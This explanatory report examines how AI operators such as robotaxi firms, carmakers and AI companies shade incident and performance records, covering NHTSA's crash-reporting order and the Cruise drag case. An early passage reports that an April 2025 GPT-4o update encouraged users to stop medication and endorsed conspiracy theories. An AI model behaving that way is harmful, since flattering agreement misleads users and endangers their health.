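# How operators shade the safety and performance data that AI oversight depends on

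## Who keeps the record of an AI system in use, and why they might shade it

AI oversight depends largely on records of systems already in use, such as crash reports, medical incident reports, accuracy figures and test scores. Regulators use these records to decide whether a system may stay in service, and buyers use them to decide whether to pay for it. The operator usually writes them. In this report, an operator is any organisation that fields or runs an AI system and holds the record of how it behaves, such as a robotaxi firm, a hospital, a carmaker that receives data from its cars, or an AI company running its own models. Operators can lose money, permits or lawsuits over what the record contains, so they have reasons to shade it. Shading means making a record look better than the facts through omission, delay, narrow definition, favourable comparison, selection or, in the extreme case,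 outright falsification.

Overseers have more reason to worry about shaded records because tests before release do not settle how a system will behave. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the third week of April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT. The new version encouraged users to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI had missed the problem before release, partly because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use a chatbot. Users complained online until the company noticed, and by April 29 it had rolled the update back.

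For similar reasons, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments collect reports of harm after AI systems are released. It says that whoever designs such a reporting system must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who files it and who receives it. The answers differ a good deal between roads, hospitals and AI companies.

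### From the event to the decision

A robotaxi runs on an automated driving system, software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather (its "operational design domain"). When the car hits something, its own cameras and sensors often provide the best record of the crash, and their data goes to the firm. An employee then fills in a web form for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the firm five days from learning of a crash to report it if someone was killed or taken to hospital. NHTSA staff look through the reports for patterns that suggest a defect, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA's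 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* calls the reports "a primary source of information" on possible defects. The agency has few substitutes for them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS (2026), a research body funded by car insurers, describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

Crash reporting is less reliable for Level 2 driver assistance, software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver must supervise, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). These cars mostly belong to private owners, so the maker may learn of a crash through telematics (data the car sends back wirelessly), through a complaint, or never. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that a maker with good telematics may report more crashes than a rival because it hears of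 more. In the order itself, NHTSA uses "operator" only for a company running vehicles with an automated driving system, and calls a carmaker a "manufacturer".

When an AI system makes an error in a hospital, a clinician is usually the first person in a position to notice. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathers reports from health workers who use an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Each report contains a free-text comment, the scribe's draft and the history of edits. Enough reports can reveal a pattern, such as errors with medicines that a patient must take on a schedule. The hospital can then warn its clinicians and complain to the vendor without any regulator learning of the problem.

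If the software counts as a medical device, a medical regulator can also receive adverse-event reports, which cover devices that may have malfunctioned, or may have caused or contributed to a death or injury. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. But someone at the hospital or manufacturer first has to connect the harm to the software, which is hard when a wrong score only influenced a doctor's judgement.

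AI companies have the shortest reporting chain. Users see the fault, as they did with ChatGPT, but the company stores the conversations, and its own staff decide whether a complaint amounts to an incident, whether to write it up and whether to withdraw the model. California's SB 53 and similar state laws require large AI developers to report only serious events, called critical safety incidents. For anything milder, the public depends on what the company publishes and what spreads online. Dai and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT fault was unusually easy to share, since it seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming posts. A less striking fault that affects only a few users might never become public. Companies also publish little about how their models are used in general. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that graded 14 major developers on public transparency.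 The developers did worst on the downstream impact of their models, with an average score of 15%.

### Budgets, approvals and liability

The people in these chains have three main reasons to want a better-looking record.

Budgets matter most when a system is on trial. Suppose a hospital buys a one-year subscription to an AI scribe on the promise that it will save each doctor an hour a day. At the end of the year, the manager who argued for the purchase reports the hours saved. The manager can report the full hour by counting only time spent typing, though including time spent correcting the drafts may cut the savings in half. Choosing the more favorable measure is enough to get the contract renewed without anyone lying.

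An operator has more reason to shade its figures when a permit, a medical clearance or the release of a model can depend on them. Every crash report a robotaxi firm files could be evidence of a defect, and if NHTSA finds one, it can take the firm's vehicles off the road until they are fixed.

Liability is the third pressure. When someone sues a carmaker after a crash, one disputed fact is likely to be whether the driver-assistance software was on. Under the Standing General Order, the company must answer that question in writing within days, and must report even allegations it has not verified. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the description short. Lawsuits and crash reports overlap in practice. When NHTSA wrote to Tesla about crashes the company might not have reported, it asked for details of any lawsuit or arbitration over each one (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).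 People who want to insure AI systems see the same difficulty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier, so that companies can learn from one another's incidents.

Operators also have reasons to report accurately. Engineers need accurate data to fix their own product, and companies face civil penalties if they fail to report "timely, fully, or truthfully". NHTSA also states that most companies contact it directly, outside the formal process, as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash. This is reassuring about crashes that would have reached the news anyway, but it is weaker evidence about the rest. Bommasani and colleagues note low compliance even with some mandatory systems, such as the one for reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works better where the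 reporter shares the regulator's interest in the risk or has some legal protection.

### Eight ways to shade a record

The list below follows the life of a record, from the event to the published figure.

1. Not recording the event. Under the order a company must report only crashes of which it has "notice". NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, but a carmaker that collects no crash signal from its cars will have less of it.
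2. Not reporting it. The company knows, perhaps from a warranty claim, and files nothing.
3. Reporting late. A crash in March that reaches the regulator in September does enter the total eventually. It was missing all summer, when someone may have been deciding whether to open an investigation.
4. Omitting a fact. Every sentence in the report is true, but the report leaves out something that matters, such as what the car did after the first impact.
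5. Classing the event as milder. If another car bumps a robotaxi, nobody is hurt and the company reasonably expects the damage to stay under $1,000, it may owe no report at all. The company makes that estimate.
6. Hiding details as confidential. Confidential business information is material that a company asks a regulator to withhold from the public as a trade or commercial secret. Companies can claim it for three items in a crash report: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA still sees everything and can reject the claim, but the public sees a blank until it does. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" count as confidential.
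7. Choosing the exposure or the comparison group. Exposure is the amount of use against which one counts incidents, such as miles driven, patients seen or tasks run. NHTSA does not require companies to submit their mileage or the size of their fleets, so an operator that advertises a crash rate usually picks its own denominator. It also picks whom to compare itself with, and human drivers in old cars on fast roads make an easy rival.
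8. Publishing only the best result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or comparisons used to score AI models. If a company runs its model five times, gets scores between 61 and 68, and prints the 68, the number is genuine and still flatters the model.

Several of these act on the same ratio. Completeness is the share of reportable incidents that were in fact reported, so:

published rate = (reportable incidents × completeness) ÷ claimed exposure

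If a fleet has 100 reportable crashes in 50 million miles of automated driving, its true rate is 2 per million miles. If the operator reports only 50 of them, the published rate falls to 1 per million. The operator can also report every crash and get the same figure by adding 50 million miles driven by humans to the total. Someone who has only the published rate cannot tell whether the operator left out crashes, added miles, or had a fleet that was that safe.

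### Telling shading from an honest gap

Shading involves a choice, but a record can also look too good through honest error, such as a wrong date or a misread rule, or because nobody recorded the fact. Under earlier versions of the Standing General Order, companies sometimes labelled Level 2 software as an automated driving system and sometimes did the reverse, which looks more like confusion over a form than a plan. NHTSA is working with them to correct the errors.

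Intent is harder to establish than the gap itself, so it helps to grade the evidence for it separately. Intent is admitted or adjudicated when the operator has conceded that it misled someone or a court has found that it did. For example, Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, admitted in 2024 to filing a false crash report. Intent is alleged when a regulator, a plaintiff or an employee claims that the operator meant to mislead and the claim is unresolved. It is unproven when the gap is real but looks the same as one that arose honestly. New evidence about the people involved, such as an email, a confession or a log of who opened which file, can move a case from one grade to another even if the record stays the same.

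A missing crash lowers the reported crash rate by the same amount whatever the reason it is missing, so the grade doesn't affect the correction needed to estimate how safe a system is. The grade does matter in deciding how far to trust the operator's next report and whether to punish anyone.

Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, BlueCruise, illustrates missing data with no proven motive. Two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, happened while it was in use. Ford learned of the first from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) got in touch, according to Consumer Reports' account of the NTSB's findings. The NTSB found that Ford's telematics programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. According to the passage Consumer Reports quotes, the programmes were "never intended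 to serve" the reporting rules for Level 2 systems. In letters about the two crashes, the NTSB (2026) listed "inadequate manufacturer awareness" of reportable crashes as a safety issue and recommended that NHTSA require automatic notification. Ford's public defence, in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026), was that BlueCruise follows industry standards and that the company had made "thoughtful, deliberate" choices to keep it safe and clear to use. That does not address the crash data. A company would end up with this gap if it built its telematics to improve the product and never thought about crash reports, or if it preferred not to know about crashes.

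Tesla's late reports are harder to interpret because the company did eventually file them. In the September 2025 letter, NHTSA listed more than 120 reports with potentially concerning delays, some for crashes several months old or more. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection that it said it had since fixed, according to an NHTSA filing cited by Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA did not accuse the company of intending to mislead, so intent is unproven.

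NHTSA's questions covered each possible cause. The agency asked about faulty communication modules in the cars, which would mean missing data. It asked for a history of system outages and a description of how Tesla checks its reports, which might reveal an honest error. After receiving information that Tesla might never have reported some reportable crashes it knew of from customers' claims, the agency also asked for a list of them. For some of the late reports, Tesla had said only that it learned of the crash through an internal review of its data process, so NHTSA asked for the date an employee first heard of each one. A faulty module might explain the whole delay if nobody at Tesla knew of the crash until the review, but not if an employee knew months before the report.

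## Deciding which driving incidents must be reported

NHTSA can look for patterns only in the crashes it knows about, and the wording of its Standing General Order largely determines which ones those are. A company can comply fully with the order and still leave the agency unaware of much that its cars did. NHTSA has amended the order three times since June 2021, and some of the changes removed whole classes of crashes from the record without any deception.

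### What the order covers now

The current version of the reporting scheme took effect on June 16, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice seeking to renew the scheme, it applies to crashes on publicly accessible roads in the United States and named 106 companies as of May 2026.

Under the order, a crash is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The reporting company's car does not have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the van behind it swerves into a parked car, the robotaxi was involved in a crash, because it allegedly contributed to the van's impact. NHTSA says it made the definition broad and objective so that companies would have fewer judgement calls. The definition still requires an impact, so a robotaxi that runs a red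 light without causing one has not had a crash.

A company does not have to report a crash until it has "notice" of both the crash and the facts that make it reportable. For example, a carmaker that hears from an owner about a collision, but not that an air bag went off, may not have to report it yet. NHTSA also states that a company must update a report when it receives new information but does not have to look for it.

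A crash is reportable only if the software was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. Without this window, a crash would be missing from the data if the system handed control back one second before impact. The window is generous, since a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds. Failed attempts to switch the system on have also counted since 2023, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

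Besides deaths and trips to hospital, the five-day deadline covers crashes in which an air bag deploys in any of the vehicles or a vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If the car had an automated driving system, the deadline also covers any crash after which a vehicle needed a tow. Carmakers don't have to report milder crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance.

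Companies with automated driving systems must also report milder crashes if they reasonably expect the property damage to exceed $1,000, and these reports are due by the 15th of the month after they learn of the crash. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if their vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

### Three crashes under the current rules

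A robotaxi is waiting at a red light when a delivery van rolls into its rear bumper. Nobody is hurt. If the firm reasonably expects the damage to come to $700, it files no report. If it expects $1,400, it must include the crash in a monthly report to NHTSA, which for a crash on March 3 would be due by April 15. If instead the van's driver goes to hospital with a sore neck, or either vehicle is towed, the firm must report the crash within five days.

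Much therefore depends on the firm's damage estimate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade body, argues that a small fender bender could easily cost more than $1,000 on a modern car, especially one with sensors for automated driving. If so, honest estimates should seldom fall below the threshold, and an auditor with repair invoices could check whether a firm's estimates did so suspiciously often. NHTSA cannot check this from the reports, because they leave out minor bumps estimated below the threshold.

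In a second crash, a robotaxi pulling over at walking pace breaks a $50 slat in a garden fence. The damage is far below $1,000, but the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved and it struck an object, so the firm must report the crash the following month. If the contact leaves no mark and nobody alleges any damage, it does not count as a crash under the definition. If a Level 2 car breaks the same slat, its maker does not have to report it.

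Suppose a car's mirror clips a pedestrian, who says her arm hurts but declines an ambulance. The alleged injury makes this a crash, and the contact counts as striking a vulnerable road user. The company must report it within five calendar days, whichever kind of software was driving, so if it learns of the crash on a Friday, the report is due on Wednesday. If she later goes to hospital, the company must file an update by the 15th of the month after it learns of the visit.

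A robotaxi company will probably know within minutes that one of its cars has hit a pedestrian. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a similar crash until a lawyer writes to it six months later, and a report filed five days after that letter is on time. An analyst who wants to measure lateness therefore needs the date the company learned of the crash as well as the date of the crash itself.

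### What each version removed or delayed

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) set a one-day deadline for reporting serious crashes. The agency amended it that August as the *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting*, and again as the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). The table compares the August 2021 rules with those of 2023 and 2025.

| Event | August 2021 | April 2023 | April 2025 |
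|---|---|---|---|
| Death or trip to hospital | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user struck | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user involved but not struck | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | No longer a trigger |
| Air bag deployment | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
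| Tow-away, automated driving system | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away, Level 2 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | No longer a trigger |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, unless another vehicle did the hitting and damage is $1,000 or less |
| Nothing new to report that month | Report confirming it | Report confirming it | No report |

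The 2023 version mostly delayed reports, while the 2025 version delayed the most serious ones by four days and dropped several kinds altogether. NHTSA explains the delay by saying that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available every weekend. By its account, the agency lost little by waiting, because its own follow-up often did not start for several days.

The removals matter more. Suppose a car on Level 2 software swerves around a cyclist and scrapes a parked van, injuring nobody and deploying no air bag. Under the 2023 rules, the carmaker had to report the crash within a day if anyone alleged that the cyclist had contributed to it, but now no report is required. A crash in which a Level 2 car hits a barrier and needs a tow can also go unreported if no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital.

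A company with no new crashes used to have to report that to NHTSA every month, and a false report would have been evidence against it. Now that this requirement has ended, an analyst cannot tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to file. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), written for the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, counts this among the changes with "minimal safety cost". That may be true for finding defects, but the change leaves auditors with less evidence.

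NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have materially different information. The agency had found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused its staff. But those reports also gave it two accounts of the same crash from companies with different interests.

Because of these changes, crash totals from before and after June 2025 cover different sets of crashes, and a robotaxi firm could report fewer crashes each month without any change in how its cars drive. Every version of the rule has required a report when someone dies or is taken to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian is struck, so those crashes are more reliable for tracking trends.

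### The 2026 dispute over renewal

A federal agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and must renew that approval every few years. In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing approval for the order and received fourteen, four of them from one man. Most supported keeping the order but proposed incompatible changes.

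The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for the deepest cuts to reporting. It wanted NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting, drop all crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, and count the five-day deadline in business days. Of the three sample crashes above, the one that broke a fence would no longer be reported, and neither would the one that hit a pedestrian if the car had been Level 2.

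The alliance's best argument was about the burden of reporting. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year and allows two hours for each, including 20 minutes for a lawyer. But carmakers also have to read claims that turn out not to be reportable. Under older rules on early warnings of defects, the industry sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. The alliance estimates that roughly half of new cars now offer a form of Level 2. NHTSA defended its estimate as an industry average, but that does not really answer the point about reading claims that need no report.

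The alliance argued less convincingly that other sources would make up for the loss of Level 2 reporting if it ended. NHTSA explained in its supporting statement for the renewal that the early-warning reports do not identify which cars have Level 2 software, arrive only quarterly and cover a death only if someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. The agency added that Level 2 crash reports had informed many investigations.

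The alliance supported the five-second window by citing a United Nations regulation that uses the same figure. The change would exclude, for example, a crash in which the driver took control 12 seconds before impact. NHTSA replied that 30 seconds allows for the handover and for drivers confused about whether they or the software are in control. It also said that a significant change would make trends hard to compare, but it still added the $1,000 threshold in 2025.

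Consumer Reports objected that a carmaker can avoid "notice" by not collecting crash data, even while it uses data from the same cars to develop its product. It proposed requiring any carmaker technically able to receive data from its vehicles, or to monitor their performance, to identify and report crashes. It gave Ford's BlueCruise as an example. Ford's cars did not send certain signals, including air bag deployment, which the alliance says is the most common reason for a report under the revised order. NHTSA answered that notice already includes information from any source, not just telematics. But Consumer Reports was concerned about crashes that the carmaker had not learned of from any source.

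AAMVA wanted low-damage crashes to be reportable again. A robotaxi that fails to avoid a car rolling towards it may have a fault in how it detects or responds to traffic, whoever was to blame, and AAMVA argued that many such small failures can be an early sign of a larger defect. Its letter overstated how many crashes the 2025 rule excludes, because AAMVA read the rule as requiring both damage above $1,000 and a robotaxi that crashed alone or did the hitting, when either is enough. Its complaint still holds for low-damage crashes in which another car hits the robotaxi.

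NHTSA lists the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas among the commenters who raised issues with what companies must report and with public access to the data. It answered most requests on these topics as a group, including those for reports of near-misses, finer detail on traffic signals and congestion, and a database better suited to research. The agency promised only to consider better ways of presenting the data, and it declined to collect mileage or require independent verification.

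In its general reply, NHTSA said the order is "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and was never meant to support scorecards comparing companies. It said that near-miss reports would add to companies' burden and that, in its experience, minor crashes rarely yield useful information. It left the order unchanged.

This is a reasonable defence of a tool for finding defects, though NHTSA bases it on experience with thousands of reports and does not say how many investigations began with a minor crash. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 and 2023 orders, in which NHTSA wrote that identifying defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". The 2025 order omits that sentence.

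The reporting rules could change again, because NHTSA can amend an order much more easily than a regulation. The alliance argued that a scheme covering most new cars should go through formal rulemaking. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a law firm's note written when the order was still due to expire in April 2026, reported that a proposed regulation would appear that November. In May 2026, NHTSA was still "planning" one. The current order runs for three years from April 2025, so the duty to report ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends the order or issues a regulation.

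### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles once relied on a measure that left companies far more discretion. Under rules from 2014, companies testing self-driving cars had to report each year how often a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately, and each company decided for itself when safety had required that.

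Google's first report listed 341 of these "disengagements" in about 424,000 miles, from September 2014 to November 2015. Google explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It replayed takeovers in simulation to judge which had mattered for safety. That may have been a careful way to apply the rule, and no one has proven that Google intended to mislead. But a competitor that counted more of its takeovers would have looked worse for identical driving. A firm could also improve its figure by testing on easy roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. Cruise and Waymo, the company Google's project became, later criticised disengagements as a measure of safety.

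In 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports of more specific events, including system failures that affect driving, hard braking and vehicles immobilised on the road. Companies have less room to interpret these, since a car can measure braking force.

### Incidents that are not crashes

San Francisco's fire department kept its own log of driverless cars that got in the way of its crews. It had recorded 55 incidents in 2023 by that August, when state regulators were deciding whether to let Waymo and Cruise expand. The companies pointed to their safety records and to the training they gave emergency crews. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may delay it by several minutes, but because it hits nothing, the company does not have to file a crash report with NHTSA. The city had figures on these incidents because firefighters had recorded them.

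The federal agency has since learned of the problem through other channels. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation told developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and drove through construction zones at speed, faults that also need not involve an impact. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles over the construction-zone fault and suspended its freeway service.

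NHTSA can investigate incidents like these under its general powers, and it reads consumer complaints and news stories to find them. It also plans to set tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road. According to an entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules, NHTSA will also identify metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. Until then, the agency depends largely on people outside the company to report incidents such as a blocked ambulance.

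## Reading a crash report against the other evidence

An analyst can check a company's crash report against other records of the crash. Video shows movements that the written narrative may leave out, and the car's data gives its speed and braking to a fraction of a second. Police and fire crews note where the car came to rest and who was hurt. Later versions of the report may add facts that the company left out of the first.

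These records also have gaps. After a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco in October 2023, the city's fire department announced that crews had found her pinned under an autonomous vehicle, but didn't mention the human driver who had hit her first. Cruise's staff spent much of that night trying to correct the omission. Their own reports then left out a more serious fact, that the robotaxi had dragged her after running her over.

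Few crashes are as well documented as this one. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with its regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state. Federal regulators and prosecutors later published their own accounts.

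### The 20-foot drag

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing a downtown street against the signal when a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her into the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. A driverless Cruise car in that lane then hit her at about 19 miles an hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the next nine seconds from the car's data. The software wrongly classed the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, as it was programmed to do. It would have made an emergency stop if the software had classed the impact as a frontal collision with a person. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped again only because one wheel was turning differently from the others.

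Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have kept driving afterwards. The Nissan driver was therefore mostly responsible for the first impact, while a fault in Cruise's software caused the dragging. Cruise told everyone about the first impact but left out the dragging.

### What Cruise's staff knew by morning

Within minutes the car had sent Cruise a 14-second video, which showed staff that the Nissan had hit the woman first but ended before their own car dragged her. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, and saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. The images were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database on October 3 and afterwards, but it kept no record of which files they looked at.

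A 45-second video showing the car dragging the pedestrian was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone to it until 6:28. By then one engineer had worked out what happened from other data. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity told a chat channel of 77 employees that the car had driven forward another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, the director replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the movement was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

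At the second meeting, the leaders decided not to correct what Cruise had told the press. Just after midnight, the communications team had drafted a statement for reporters that the car came to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Nobody on the team knew then that this was false. Senior members knew by breakfast, but the team kept giving reporters the statement well into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. Cruise's head of communications argued that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press. That may be legally correct, but it's a poor excuse for repeating a statement you know is false.

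### What Cruise showed and told each agency

Cruise planned to play the full video to each agency and answer questions. Before the meeting with NHTSA, six employees discussed what to show and decided on the full video, so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". According to notes of the discussion, the deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA raised it. NHTSA had already asked Cruise, in an email that morning, to cover how the car behaved "following impact".

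The video kept freezing during the meeting. At least once, the director of systems integrity stopped it after the impact to take questions and did not restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the drag. Afterwards, a company lawyer told a colleague that the meeting had gone as well as it could, but that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, so at least one lawyer knew that NHTSA had missed the most important part.

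| Agency | What it saw and heard on October 3 | How it learned of the drag |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video with connection problems; Cruise did not mention the drag | An adviser noticed the car move again, according to a Cruise executive, but did not ask about a drag |
| NHTSA | Video that cut out; Cruise did not mention the drag | From the full video, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. that day |
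| Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed; Cruise did not mention the drag | From another government agency |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call; Cruise did not mention the drag | Cruise sent the full video on October 19 |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times, with no technical trouble | By watching the video |

The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting said they had played the full version, though with glitches, and one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff searched the presenter's computer but could not determine which version was played. Ten days later, when Cruise showed the DMV a different video, an official objected that this was not what the department had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. That request could fit either account.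 The full video had nine camera views, but according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report, so did the 14-second video and a 12-second clip made from it, both of which ended before the drag.

There is a similar dispute over the phone call. Cruise's employee said he offered to show the full video and that the California Public Utilities Commission's analyst declined. The analyst swore that the employee made no such offer. A second commission employee, who handled the written request for data, stated in a declaration that Cruise had not volunteered any video to them either. Cruise's one useful piece of evidence is a comment in an internal document from October 10 that the company had offered the video. The comment predates the dispute, which makes it more credible than a recollection from months later.

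The afternoon meeting with the city agencies comes close to a controlled test of the video's effect. Cruise's staff again did not mention the drag, but this time the video worked. Officials saw the car move with the woman underneath, asked about it and had Cruise replay the video as many as half a dozen times. A Cruise employee who was also watching it for the first time compared it to a "jolt of lightning". NHTSA and the DMV would probably have asked the same questions if they had seen the whole video clearly.

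### What the written reports left out

Cruise filed its one-day report with NHTSA at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, almost 11 hours after the first internal message about the drag. The form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had assigned the report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the drag. Three people were asked to approve his draft, including the deputy general counsel who had called the robotaxi's movement after the crash the biggest issue that morning. Cruise then changed the description of the Nissan "launching" the pedestrian in front of the robotaxi to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the drag.

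Some employees later argued that the narrative needed to cover only the collision itself. The words "post-crash" make that argument hard to accept, and the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system disagreed with it.

Before filing the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One said there was none, meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news at all and filed the same narrative again, with a statement that there were no updates. No lawyer checked the report. Quinn Emanuel dates it to October 10 and NHTSA to October 11. Forbes had reported the drag on October 6, at least four days earlier.

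General Motors then pressed Cruise to put the drag in writing. Cruise's chief legal officer told staff to add it, although another company lawyer thought this was unnecessary because a recall notice would soon cover it. In the updated report of November 3, a month after the crash, Cruise added one sentence saying that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

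Cruise's written answer to the California commission on October 19 was incomplete in a subtler way. Cruise wrote that its car had pulled out of the lane before its final stop, but did not mention that a person was underneath it. Someone who read the letter without opening the attached video would have thought the car was just carefully clearing the road.

### How the omission came to light

According to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024), NHTSA said it discovered the details missing from Cruise's report after watching video it had requested from the company. The agency opened a defect investigation on October 16. The public learned of the dragging after the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors told a Forbes reporter about it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not told it that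 the car moved again. Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles.

Even without Cruise's data, an outsider could have worked out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, from the distance between the point of impact and where the car ended up. On the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone with footage from before the impact could compare it with bystanders' video of the car's final position.

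Three authorities penalised the company. Cruise agreed to pay the California commission $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of extra reporting, including its mileage in each zip code and its cars' known traffic violations. Cruise also reviewed its past reports and added details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The consent order presents Cruise's knowledge of the drag only as something NHTSA "asserted".

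Cruise conceded more in November 2024. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on a criminal charge for three years while the company meets their conditions. Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. It also paid $500,000, which brought its three penalties to about $2.1 million.

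### What the evidence shows about intent

Quinn Emanuel had reached a milder conclusion in January 2024. It found poor leadership and bad judgement, but wrote that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead a regulator. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to the city agencies the same day, and someone planning to hide the drag is unlikely to have done either. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any regulators. It also heard second-hand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

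Cruise later admitted intent for the report to NHTSA, which settles that report's grade. The admission does not establish who intended what, because the Justice Department's announcement names no individual and the company accepted the charge as part of a deal to avoid prosecution. It also does not cover the DMV meeting or the call to the California commission, where intent to mislead remains an allegation.

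Luu thinks the behaviour the law firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. This is one engineer's impression, but it should worry anyone who relies on records from such companies. NHTSA had the video because it asked for it, but for most crashes an analyst has only the form.

Cruise has since stopped operating, and NHTSA closed its defect investigation.

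### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's audit of Tesla (AQ25002) is about late reports rather than incomplete ones. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed.

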